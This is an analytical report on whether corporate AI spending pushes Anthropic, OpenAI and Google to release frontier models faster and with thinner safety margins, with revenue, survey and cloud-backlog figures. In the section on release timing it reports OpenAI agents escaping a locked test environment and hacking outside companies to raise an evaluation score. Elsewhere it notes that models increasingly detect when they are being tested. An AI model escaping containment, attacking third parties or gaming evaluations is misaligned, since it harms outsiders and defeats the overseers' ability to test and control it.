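# Corporate demand and the speed of frontier AI releases

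## The claim and the terms it needs

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them and now release new ones every few weeks or months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside inspection of such firms, defines a developer as any company that trains frontier models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. Companies in other industries pay to use the models and provide much of the developers' revenue. One explanation for the pace of releases is that developers hurry because corporate customers reward whoever has the best model on sale, and that this hurry reduces testing and safeguards. Others believe that companies are cautious buyers whose contracts and audits make developers more careful.

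### How a frontier model reaches a company

A corporate customer can buy directly from the developer in two ways. It can write software that sends text to the model and gets text back through an application programming interface (API), which the developer bills by the amount of text. Or it can buy subscriptions for its staff, who use the model in a chat window or a coding tool. Some plans combine the two. A seat on Anthropic's plan for large organisations cost $20 a month in August 2026, plus usage at API rates, according to ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, a page that tracks the company's prices.

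Many companies buy instead through a cloud provider, a firm that rents out computing power and often resells models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to Anthropic's Claude models this way, although Google also builds rival models. A company may also use a frontier model without choosing one, because a supplier has built it into other software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer service chatbot designed by one company and powered by another company's model. The chatbot's maker is then the model developer's customer, and it decides when to replace one model with the next.

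An invented insurer has 300 claims handlers. In January a department head puts twenty of them on a team subscription at $25 a seat, paying the $500 a month by company card without asking anyone. The handlers use the model to summarise medical reports. In March the security office finds out and stops the trial, because policyholders' records have been going to an outside firm. The insurer's procurement cycle begins only then. A procurement cycle is the steps and dates by which an organisation evaluates, approves, buys and renews a product. The lawyers ask for zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store the customer's prompts or the model's answers. The claims team runs the model over 500 closed files and compares its summaries with the ones staff wrote. Finance would rather buy through the cloud provider that already hosts the insurer's systems, but the handlers want the ready-made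 chat tool, with logs of who asked what. In September the insurer signs a two-year contract with the developer and promises a minimum spend.

Anthropic's corporate users who do not write code average under $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), which cites the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. At $70 each, the 300 handlers would cost $252,000 a year, which would put the insurer among the 11,900 customers that bring Anthropic more than $100,000. The developer's backlog includes any money the insurer has promised to pay but the developer has not yet earned. If the insurer spends twice as much in its second year as in its first, its net revenue retention (what last year's customers spend now, as a percentage of what they spent then) is 200 per cent.

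Suppose a rival's model then writes better summaries. To switch, the insurer must run the 500 files again, rewrite its instructions to the model, retrain the handlers and consult its lawyers again. The money, time and risk involved are its switching cost. Much of the argument over corporate demand depends on how high that cost is.

### From training to general release

Months can pass between a developer finishing a model and an insurer being able to buy it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then alternate between refining and testing the model until it meets their specifications. At that point they can use it themselves. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic told prospective investors that its models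 write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research.

Selling the model is a separate decision. In a staged release, the developer offers it to selected organisations first and to everyone later, or never. In a general release, anyone who pays and accepts the terms can use it. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model the company had publicly deemed too risky for public release. *Anthropic sets AI performance records with new Mythos 5, Fable 5* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company launched two newer models on 9 June. By July, companies were paying for Fable 5.

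Customers have a direct stake in when a model goes on sale, but a much smaller one in what the developer does with it beforehand. But a model can do damage before anyone sells it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a security evaluation. A later release date would not have prevented this. The incident made OpenAI pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

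### Four premises and a rival claim

The claim that corporate demand speeds up releases at the expense of safety breaks down into four premises:

1. Developers depend on income from corporate customers.
2. That income moves quickly to newer or better models.
3. Developers therefore release models sooner than they otherwise would.
4. Sooner release leaves a thinner safety margin.

The conclusion needs all four, and each could be false while the others are true. Dependence on corporate customers is the least contested. By Sacra's figures, customers worth at least $100,000 a year supplied 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. But a developer could depend on corporate customers and still have little reason to rush releases, if long contracts and high switching costs kept those customers from leaving and its income steady.

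It is harder to tell whether the money moves, and towards what. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, have a half-life of about six weeks. Card and billing data from some 70,000 companies suggest slower movement. In July 2026 the older Opus 4.8 took 28 per cent of those companies' spending on Anthropic models and the costlier Fable 5 took 8 per cent, according to figures collected in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive called the danger of companies moving to cheaper models "existential". If customers mostly chase lower prices, a developer that wants to keep them should cut its prices or build smaller models, and it gains less by rushing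 out its most powerful one.

The words "than they otherwise would" make premise 3 a comparison with a world that nobody has observed. A quick succession of AI models is not enough to establish the premise, since developers might have kept the same pace without corporate customers. On the link to safety, Bengio and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Economists have built formal models of such races, and the results depend heavily on what customers value.

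The rival claim also starts from developers' dependence on corporate customers. If these customers supply the income, they can make demands, and a company with regulators, lawyers and a reputation to protect may demand safety. It can write safety requirements into contracts or ask for independent audits, and its own insurer may refuse to cover a careless supplier. Developers who want the business then test more than they otherwise would, which increases the safety margin.

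Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to ask for extra contractual protections, according to Nolan. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to make its models available for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. These customers would therefore be reacting to the trouble that followed a restriction. Customers can use their leverage against restrictions as well as for them.

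Both claims may be partly right, because buyers do not bear every kind of harm. The hypothetical insurer suffers if the model leaks medical records or invents a diagnosis, and will pay to prevent that. It suffers very little if a stranger uses the same model to write malicious software. Economists call such a harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction, so the price does not reflect it. Bengio and colleagues point out that many potential harms from AI are externalities and that companies may therefore invest too little in reducing them. Corporate demand could increase the margin against leaks and errors while reducing the margin against misuse and loss of control.

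### How to measure speed and margin

Deployment speed includes both how soon a model is offered to customers after it is trained and how often new models appear. The frequency is easier to observe, but it depends on which models one counts. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. If one includes Opus 5, a cheaper model released on 24 July, the gaps are 45 and 39 days. The hypothetical insurer, which took from March to September to sign, would have signed for a different model from the one it tested.

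To measure a model's time to market, an observer would want four dates: the end of training, the first internal use, the first outside customer and general sale. The later dates are usually public, but the earlier ones seldom are, and the end of training is hard to date when developers alternate between training and testing. The first day of wide internal use might be the best starting point, if developers disclosed it.

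The safety margin is the testing, safeguards and spare time that a developer keeps beyond what it needs to ship a working product. Checking that a model writes code that runs is part of making the product. Checking that it will not help a novice make a biological weapon belongs to the margin, and so do the extra safeguards that several developers added in 2025 when their tests could not rule that out. One could measure the margin by:

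- the days that outside testers had with the finished model;
- the share of planned safety tests complete on release day;
- how often attackers get past the safeguards;
- the staff and computing power that the developer reserves for this work.

Because the margin includes spare time, measuring it only in days would make premise 4 true by definition, since faster release would always reduce it. But a developer might release a month earlier and still run every test by using more people or machines. Evidence for premise 4 therefore has to come from skipped tests, weakened safeguards or missed problems. The rival claim depends on the meaning of "working product". If the term meant whatever customers insist on, safeguards required by a contract would not count as margin, and buyers could never increase it. The term therefore has to mean a product that does its task.

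An unchanged testing schedule can provide less safety than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so that dangerous abilities may go undetected. A developer that gave each new model the same three weeks of tests could be losing safety margin with each release.

### Other pressures on a release date

Corporate customers are one of several reasons developers hurry to release models. Developers also compete for consumers, the individuals who use a chatbot for tasks like homework or recipes. Consumers don't negotiate contracts or run security reviews, and they can switch quickly, so an impressive launch may matter more to them than to a corporate customer such as an insurer.

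Investors want growth and have a lot of money at stake. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. But investors' influence does not always favour new models. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that a public listing would push Anthropic to prioritise making its coding tool cheaper to run over expanding what the tool can do. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out its legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose.

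Governments also add pressure. Many see AI as important to economic and strategic strength, and American developers and officials fear that a slowdown at home would give China the lead.

Developers also have research aims that don't come from customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop" by having AI models do the research that produces better ones. Anthropic also says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Such an aim is a strong reason to train a model and use it internally, but a weaker reason to sell it early, except that sales pay for the next model.

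These pressures are hard to separate in practice because investors prize revenue, and much of it comes from companies. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) described their industry as under enormous commercial pressure. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the signatories as writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. That phrase doesn't specify what the companies are competing for.

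### Why the driver is hidden

Corporate demand is hidden in the sense that developers seldom give it as the reason for a release date, though they need not be keeping it secret. They announce a new model with test scores and a price, while the people who choose the date see customer demand in revenue reports. If spending falls and managers notice, that is enough to prompt an earlier release, even if no customer asks for one.

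OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within about two weeks the model had taken some 13 per cent of corporate AI spending, against 8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable models. *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, relays a Reuters story that Anthropic was by then considering an earlier release of its next model. A week earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for AI development to slow down. Lost corporate business is the obvious explanation for an earlier release, but Anthropic was also weeks away from filing to sell shares, and weak sales would have worried investors.

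We can isolate the effect of corporate customers by imagining the same developers with the same rivals, consumers, investors, governments and research ambitions, but no corporate customers. The developers would have less money for computing power and would probably train fewer models, which would slow development. But the claim about deployment speed concerns a model that already exists, so we need to compare when the same model would go on sale with and without corporate customers.

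If the four premises are right, the release comes later because no company is about to move its budget to a competitor, and the developer uses some of the delay for safety work. If the rival claim is right, safety gets worse because no lawyer asks for an audit, no security office stops a trial, and the model goes out to consumers who check nothing. Or the release date may barely move, because competition for consumers and investors was already determining it.

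Nobody can run this experiment, but developers differ in how much they rely on corporate customers. Anthropic relies on them heavily, which is why Axios thought it more exposed than its rivals to a drop in corporate spending. If corporate demand sets release dates, such a drop should shift Anthropic's release dates more than those of a developer with a large consumer business.

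## How much AI developers earn from corporate customers

### Anthropic

Anthropic earned more in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, then $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion in the next three quarters, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's prospectus. The first public version of that prospectus, dated 26 October, covered only the half-year to June, when revenue was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Anthropic had told investors on 14 October that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), and an amended prospectus of 2 November raised that figure to just under $17 billion. Revenue growth slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter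 to about 47 per cent in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Sacra groups Anthropic's customers by how much they pay, so we have to infer the share of revenue that comes from businesses. Customers who pay at least $100,000 a year supply 74 per cent of revenue and pay about $2.2 million each on average. Very few of them can be private individuals, so the corporate share is unlikely to be much below 74 per cent. Some 40 million smaller customers supply the other 26 per cent, at roughly $230 a year each. They include people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot, freelance programmers and small firms.

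The split between usage charges and subscriptions suggests a similar corporate share. In the first nine months of 2026, usage charges made up 79 per cent of revenue and subscriptions 21 per cent. Usage charges are only a rough measure of corporate revenue, because some companies buy subscriptions and some individuals pay by usage, but these two errors partly cancel out. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, put the corporate share at 80 per cent in June, before the prospectus was public. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* put it at more than 80 per cent. A reasonable working figure is 80 per cent.

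A few very large customers provide much of Anthropic's revenue. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million. The five largest provided about $8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about a quarter of revenue. Losing one of those five would, on average, cost Anthropic more than losing several million of its small customers.

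Little of this income is guaranteed, because many customers pay for what they use and make no multi-year commitment. Anthropic's backlog was $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than it earned in the previous three months. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, roughly $2 billion over nine months, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. Some outside experts told Fried that much of this was distillation, in which someone puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers.

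Consumers matter much less to Anthropic. The market research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4 per cent of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6 per cent for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 27.4 per cent for Google's Gemini, according to MediaPost. Anthropic also has no advertising business (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so people who use Claude without paying bring in no revenue.

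### OpenAI

OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, reaching $10 billion for the first time, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). About half came from companies and half from consumers, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

The even split is recent. 孙 (2026) reports in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said corporate revenue doubled in the third quarter while consumer revenue grew by 20 per cent. These figures imply that companies paid about $2.5 billion of the second quarter's $6.7 billion, or 37 per cent, and supplied about three quarters of the growth between the two quarters.

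OpenAI has moved resources in the same direction, putting more into its coding tool, Codex, and dropping a video app and some other projects, 孙 writes. Friar has also said that Anthropic's success showed her the value of selling through outside cloud providers, which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had limited. She expects such sales to contribute strongly in 2027, according to 杨's *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (2026). If she is right, the corporate share will probably keep rising.

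The consumer half comes mostly from the roughly 100 million people who pay for ChatGPT, out of 1.2 billion who use it each week. They pay about $4 a week each. Advertising adds a little, and was earning $1 billion a year by the end of August, less than 200 days after ads launched. A developer with this many paying users would still have their income if it lost a large corporate account.

Some of those people use ChatGPT at work. More than 60 per cent of Americans who use AI say they use it for their jobs, according to MediaPost. If a claims handler at the hypothetical insurer pays for ChatGPT with her own card and uses it to summarise medical reports, OpenAI probably records her as a consumer, and she can cancel as easily as any other consumer.

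Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently, so their reported revenues are not directly comparable. If a company pays $100 for Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and counts the $20 as a cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI would record only $80 on some of its own sales through partners, according to 凤凰网科技. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If they kept 20 per cent of such sales, as in this hypothetical example, subtracting their share would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $17 billion to about $15.3 billion. Its corporate income would still be more than twice OpenAI's $5 billion.

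News reports often quote annualised revenue instead, which is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September, although its revenue for the quarter just ended, multiplied by four, was only $40 billion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's was $80 billion at the end of October. Annualised figures are useful for spotting a change in the sales trend, but they match a full year's revenue only if customers keep spending at the latest rate, which those who pay by usage have not committed to do.

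### Google

Google's AI revenue from corporate customers is harder to determine because its parent company, Alphabet, reports revenue by line of business rather than by model. Google earns money from Gemini, its family of models, in several of those lines. Companies pay for Gemini through Google Cloud and the office software Workspace, individuals buy subscriptions, and Google sells advertising in its search engine, which Gemini helps to run. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. Any split of Gemini revenue between companies and consumers would depend on how an accountant allocated it.

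The size of Google's other business matters more than the split. Alphabet took in more than $400 billion in 2025, nearly three quarters of it from advertising. Advertisers are companies too, but they pay to reach people, not to use a model, so they don't count as corporate customers here. Google could lose every corporate user of Gemini and remain very profitable. It also earns something when a company picks Claude over Gemini, because it resells Claude, rents computing power to Anthropic and owns part of Anthropic.

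### Why surveys name different leaders

Surveys estimate how companies divide their spending among AI developers, which cannot be worked out from the developers' own accounts. Two prominent surveys differ on which developer receives the most. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed about 495 US decision-makers in late 2025 and estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of companies' spending on model APIs and OpenAI 27 per cent. In January 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that OpenAI received about 56 per cent of large companies' spending on models, based on answers from 100 executives.

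Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI. Two other sources, Ramp and the US Census Bureau, have no such stake. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays bills, publishes data on which developers its customers pay. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI at all.

| Source | Who is covered | What is counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, late 2025 | About 495 US decision-makers | Spending on model APIs | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% |
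| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 executives of companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Spending on models | OpenAI about 56% |
| Ramp, April 2026 | Companies that pay through Ramp | Number of companies paying each developer | Anthropic ahead of OpenAI for the first time |
| US Census Bureau, end of 2025 | A very large sample of US businesses | Whether the business recently used AI | Nearly a fifth |

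Each venture firm found that a company it had invested in was leading, which is a reason for suspicion. Wang and colleagues disclose their firm's stake at the start and say they checked their results against outside data. These data included a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies, of which around 85 per cent used OpenAI and nearly 55 per cent used Anthropic. The panel supports their finding that more large companies use OpenAI, but it doesn't test the 56 per cent figure, which is a share of spending.

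Differences between the samples could explain the disagreement without any bias. Wang and colleagues covered only very large companies, 88 per cent of them with revenue above $1 billion, and left out start-ups that make AI coding tools. Those start-ups buy huge amounts of text from models, and coding is where Anthropic is strongest. Suppose that 100 large companies spend $7 million each on models, the average in the survey, with 56 per cent going to OpenAI and 20 per cent to Anthropic. If ten coding start-ups also spend $60 million each, with 75 per cent going to Anthropic and 15 per cent to OpenAI, the ranking reverses, with Anthropic getting 45 per cent of the total and OpenAI 37 per cent. Only the $7 million and the 56 per cent are real figures, and the other inputs are invented for illustration.

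The two firms also counted different things. Menlo's figure covers only APIs, so it leaves out ChatGPT seats, while the other survey has no such restriction. Neither firm can say much about money that goes to an intermediary. For example, Microsoft's Copilot was the leading workplace chat tool among the companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed, and a company that buys it pays Microsoft, whichever developer built the underlying model.

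The sample adds more doubt. With 100 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either side of a result such as the 44 per cent who had Anthropic's models in regular use. This sample wasn't random, since the executives came from a vendor's database and all worked at companies already deploying AI. They also reported their own spending.

The developers' accounts give a rough check on both surveys. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion and OpenAI's was about $3.8 billion. If companies supplied four fifths of Anthropic's revenue, it earned about $1.1 billion from them. OpenAI earned less than that from companies only if they supplied under about 30 per cent of its revenue, and by the second quarter of 2026 they supplied 37 per cent. OpenAI may well have led in overall corporate income at the time of the surveys,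 while Anthropic already led in APIs. Both surveys also describe a much smaller market than today's, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown about twelvefold in a year.

Ramp's data come from payment records, so they don't depend on executives' memories. According to Axios, the data showed Anthropic with more business customers than OpenAI for the first time in April 2026. But Ramp's customers lean towards young American technology firms, and its records miss companies that get Claude as part of their Amazon bill, rely on free accounts or use a model inside another supplier's software. This is a serious gap because so much of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud providers. Counting paying companies also gives a start-up with a single $20 seat the same weight as a bank that spends $10 million.

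### Few adopters, fast-growing spending

The Census Bureau has the broadest sample, about 1.2 million businesses. Every two weeks it asks part of the sample whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked about AI used in producing goods or services, and about a tenth of businesses said yes. When it broadened the question to AI used in any business function, the figure rose to nearly a fifth.

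Even a fifth of businesses seems modest beside a twelvefold rise in one developer's revenue, because the Bureau counts businesses and revenue also depends on how much each one spends. The hypothetical insurer counts as one adopter whether twenty of its handlers share a trial at $500 a month or all 300 use the model at $21,000 a month ($252,000 a year), 42 times as much.

Large companies also have little effect on the share of businesses that use AI. About 250 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. The United States has roughly six million businesses with employees, so if all 250 had started using AI on the same day, the adoption rate would have risen by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

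Most of Anthropic's growth has come from customers it already had. In June, PitchBook estimated the company's net revenue retention at 140 per cent, and at most 170 per cent. The actual figure in September was about 900 per cent, according to Sacra, which means that the previous year's customers were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue had grown about twelvefold. The two measures may not cover exactly the same months, but they suggest that roughly three quarters of current revenue comes from customers who were already paying a year ago.

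Much of the extra spending comes from agents. A chatbot user asks a question and reads the answer, while an agent fixing a fault in a program may call the model many times as it reads files, edits them and runs tests. A customer's bill can therefore grow without any new users. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had unintentionally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Usage has grown even faster than revenue, because price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's sales between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan.

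Corporate spending has plenty of room to grow. Fried reports that Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of total third-quarter expenses at the Fortune 500 companies that pay it at least $100,000 a year. The large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed expected to raise their average spending on models from about $7 million to $11.6 million in 2026. Payments that are a tiny share of each customer's expenses add up, across thousands of customers, to most of the developer's income.

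### How far each developer depends on companies

The share of a developer's revenue that comes from companies can overstate its dependence on them, because investors may be covering many of its costs. It is therefore useful to compare corporate revenue with costs. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion. If four fifths of its revenue came from companies, they covered 78 per cent of those expenses. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its costs were about $21 billion. Corporate customers covered roughly a quarter of them, consumers covered another quarter, and the rest had to come from money investors had put in.

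Premise 1 holds firmly for Anthropic, which could not withstand a long fall in corporate spending. At the end of September, the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay its expenses at the third quarter's rate for nearly two years with no revenue. But it has promised its suppliers far more than that for computing power.

Corporate customers provide about half of OpenAI's revenue and now account for most of its growth. In November, the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times. Investors pay such prices because they expect growth, so a drop in corporate spending would probably hurt OpenAI's next fundraising round well before the company ran out of money.

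Corporate demand gives Google a reason to improve Gemini and sell it aggressively, but Google doesn't depend on that demand to fund its research, because advertising would keep paying for it.

Of the three developers, Anthropic therefore relies most on corporate customers and Google least. OpenAI is between them, but its position has shifted. Consumers still supplied more than 60 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so it can serve as an example of a mainly consumer business when comparing release dates up to that summer. It is much less useful as a contrast with Anthropic for later releases, including GPT-6 Astra in September.

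## Cloud revenue and the compute that developers must pay for

Cloud providers resell AI models to companies, so their revenue may also reflect corporate demand. That revenue is growing very fast, but part of the growth comes from AI developers, who rent chips from the same providers. The rental contracts could also support premise 3, that developers release models sooner than they otherwise would, because a developer owes the rent whether or not anyone buys its models.

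### Growth and backlog

Sales at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, rose 39.3 per cent from a year earlier to $46.0 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, grew by 48 per cent, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) puts Azure's revenue at $33.17 billion. Google Cloud had the lowest revenue of the three but grew fastest, by 103 per cent to $30.7 billion, as Haranas reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (2026).

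These totals mix several kinds of business. AWS revenue includes what an insurer pays to store its claims files, what it pays to send those files to Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, and what Anthropic pays to rent Amazon's chips to train the next Claude. Google's total also includes sales of systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, which it now installs in customers' data centres. Its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, called those sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Haranas quotes him as naming AI labs, banks and other companies among the sources of demand.

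Figures for the model services alone are a closer measure of corporate demand for AI. Amazon reports that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier. Companies that were already using Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses, more than quadrupled their spending in a year. The dollar amounts are less clear. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon calls Bedrock a multi-billion-dollar service, but Bedrock could still be a small part of a cloud business with annualised revenue of $184 billion.

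Cloud revenue can also understate demand, because providers cannot rent out chips they have not installed. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 6,000 a day, and that customers take the new capacity almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If that is right, AWS's growth rate partly reflects how quickly Amazon can add capacity.

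Backlogs have grown faster than revenue at both Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's commercial backlog rose from $259 billion in September 2024 to $392 billion in September 2025, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, and has since risen 73 per cent to $677 billion. AWS's backlog at least doubled in a year, to $578 billion, 鲍 reports. At its latest quarterly revenue, AWS would need more than three years to earn that much. Alphabet's backlog was $567.7 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The three figures aren't fully comparable, since Microsoft's includes office software and Alphabet's covers the whole company.

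### Developers' own promises

The three backlogs total about $1.8 trillion, but some of that is money AI developers have promised to pay for computing power. A developer that expects its sales to grow signs a contract for several years of chips, and the cloud provider adds the contract to its backlog. An investor may then take the backlog as proof that customers want AI, although this part of it reflects only the developer's own sales forecast.

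None of the three headline figures separates developers from other customers, but the size of some increases is a clue. Google's cloud backlog nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026, to more than $460 billion, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). It grew by more than $200 billion in a quarter when Google Cloud's revenue was just over $20 billion. A few enormous contracts for computing power are a more likely explanation than thousands of ordinary companies signing that much at once. Microsoft's backlog a year ago covered "numerous products" and customers of all sizes, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, but most of the growth in such a backlog can still come from one or two customers.

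Anthropic's accounts show that it has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. At the end of September, customers had contracted to pay Anthropic $13.8 billion. Three months earlier, it had already committed to pay suppliers about $265.6 billion, roughly 19 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the $13.8 billion counts customers who pay by usage only for their minimum spend, if they have one. Even so, Anthropic is relying mainly on sales it expects to make, rather than signed contracts, to cover the $265.6 billion.

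Some of the money also comes from the cloud providers themselves. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. If a provider invests in a developer and the developer uses the cash to rent the provider's chips, the provider's revenue rises without any spending by corporate customers. Similarly, Rijo reports that $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog (about 3 per cent) comes from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns.

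### One dollar through the chain

Suppose the hypothetical insurer spends $1 on Claude through a cloud provider. The provider keeps 20 cents and passes 80 cents to the developer. The developer then rents chips from the same provider for 50 cents to answer the insurer's questions and help develop its next model. The 20 cents and 50 cents are invented figures. Together, the two firms report more than $1 in revenue, and how much more depends on the sales route and the accounting.

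| How the insurer buys | Developer's revenue | Cloud provider's revenue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | $1.00 | $0.50 rent | $1.50 |
| Through the provider, and the developer records the full price | $1.00 | $0.20 fee and $0.50 rent | $1.70 |
| Through the provider, and the developer records only what it receives | $0.80 | $1.00 sale and $0.50 rent | $2.30 |

Anthropic's accounting follows the middle row. Some of OpenAI's sales through partners follow the last row, in which the provider would normally record the customer's whole payment as revenue. Even if both firms report correctly, adding their revenues together to measure corporate spending on AI counts some money twice. Subtracting what each firm pays the other corrects this. In the middle row, the developer keeps 30 cents after paying the fee and the rent, and the provider keeps 70 cents, so the total is $1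 again.

According to Microsoft, the clothing company Levi Strauss uses OpenAI and Anthropic models through Microsoft's cloud as it brings together more than 1,000 AI agents. Levi Strauss's payments could therefore appear in the revenue of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Backlogs can repeat the double counting a year or more ahead. If the insurer has signed for next year, the developer's backlog includes its dollar and the cloud provider's backlog includes the 50 cents of rent. The provider's backlog includes that rent even if the insurer has signed nothing. Developers can also pay rent with investors' money instead of revenue from customers. OpenAI's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about twice its revenue, so some of what it pays cloud providers probably comes from investors.

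Cloud providers' financial accounts are therefore good evidence that spending on computing power is growing quickly, but weaker evidence about who wants the models. The revenue developers earn from their customers is a better measure of that demand. The contracts behind the backlog matter more for their effect on the developers that signed them.

### What Anthropic owes

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by a factor of three. Anthropic's prospectus lists $265.6 billion in fixed or minimum commitments as of 30 June 2026. Mowshowitz, writing two days after the prospectus appeared in October, put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

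Both figures can be right because they measure different things. A contract signed in July would be missing from a count made on 30 June, even if the company described it elsewhere in an October prospectus. A count of minimum payments also leaves out anything Anthropic expects to buy above the minimum. The gap of more than $500 billion would then consist of later contracts and spending that Anthropic plans but could still cut. The split matters because later contracts may be just as binding as the earlier ones, whereas planned spending puts no pressure on a developer that is willing to change its plans. The $265.6 billion is the safer figure for what Anthropic was committed to paying as of 30 June, but it is probably too low for what Anthropic owes now.

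Both totals are large compared with Anthropic's sales, which averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If Anthropic paid the $265.6 billion in equal instalments, it would owe $2.2 billion a month over ten years or $4.4 billion a month over five. The larger total, spread over ten years, would come to $6.7 billion a month, more than its current revenue. Payments will probably be lower at first, as new data centres open one by one, but a company that signs for this much computing power has to keep growing to pay for it.

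### What a month's delay costs

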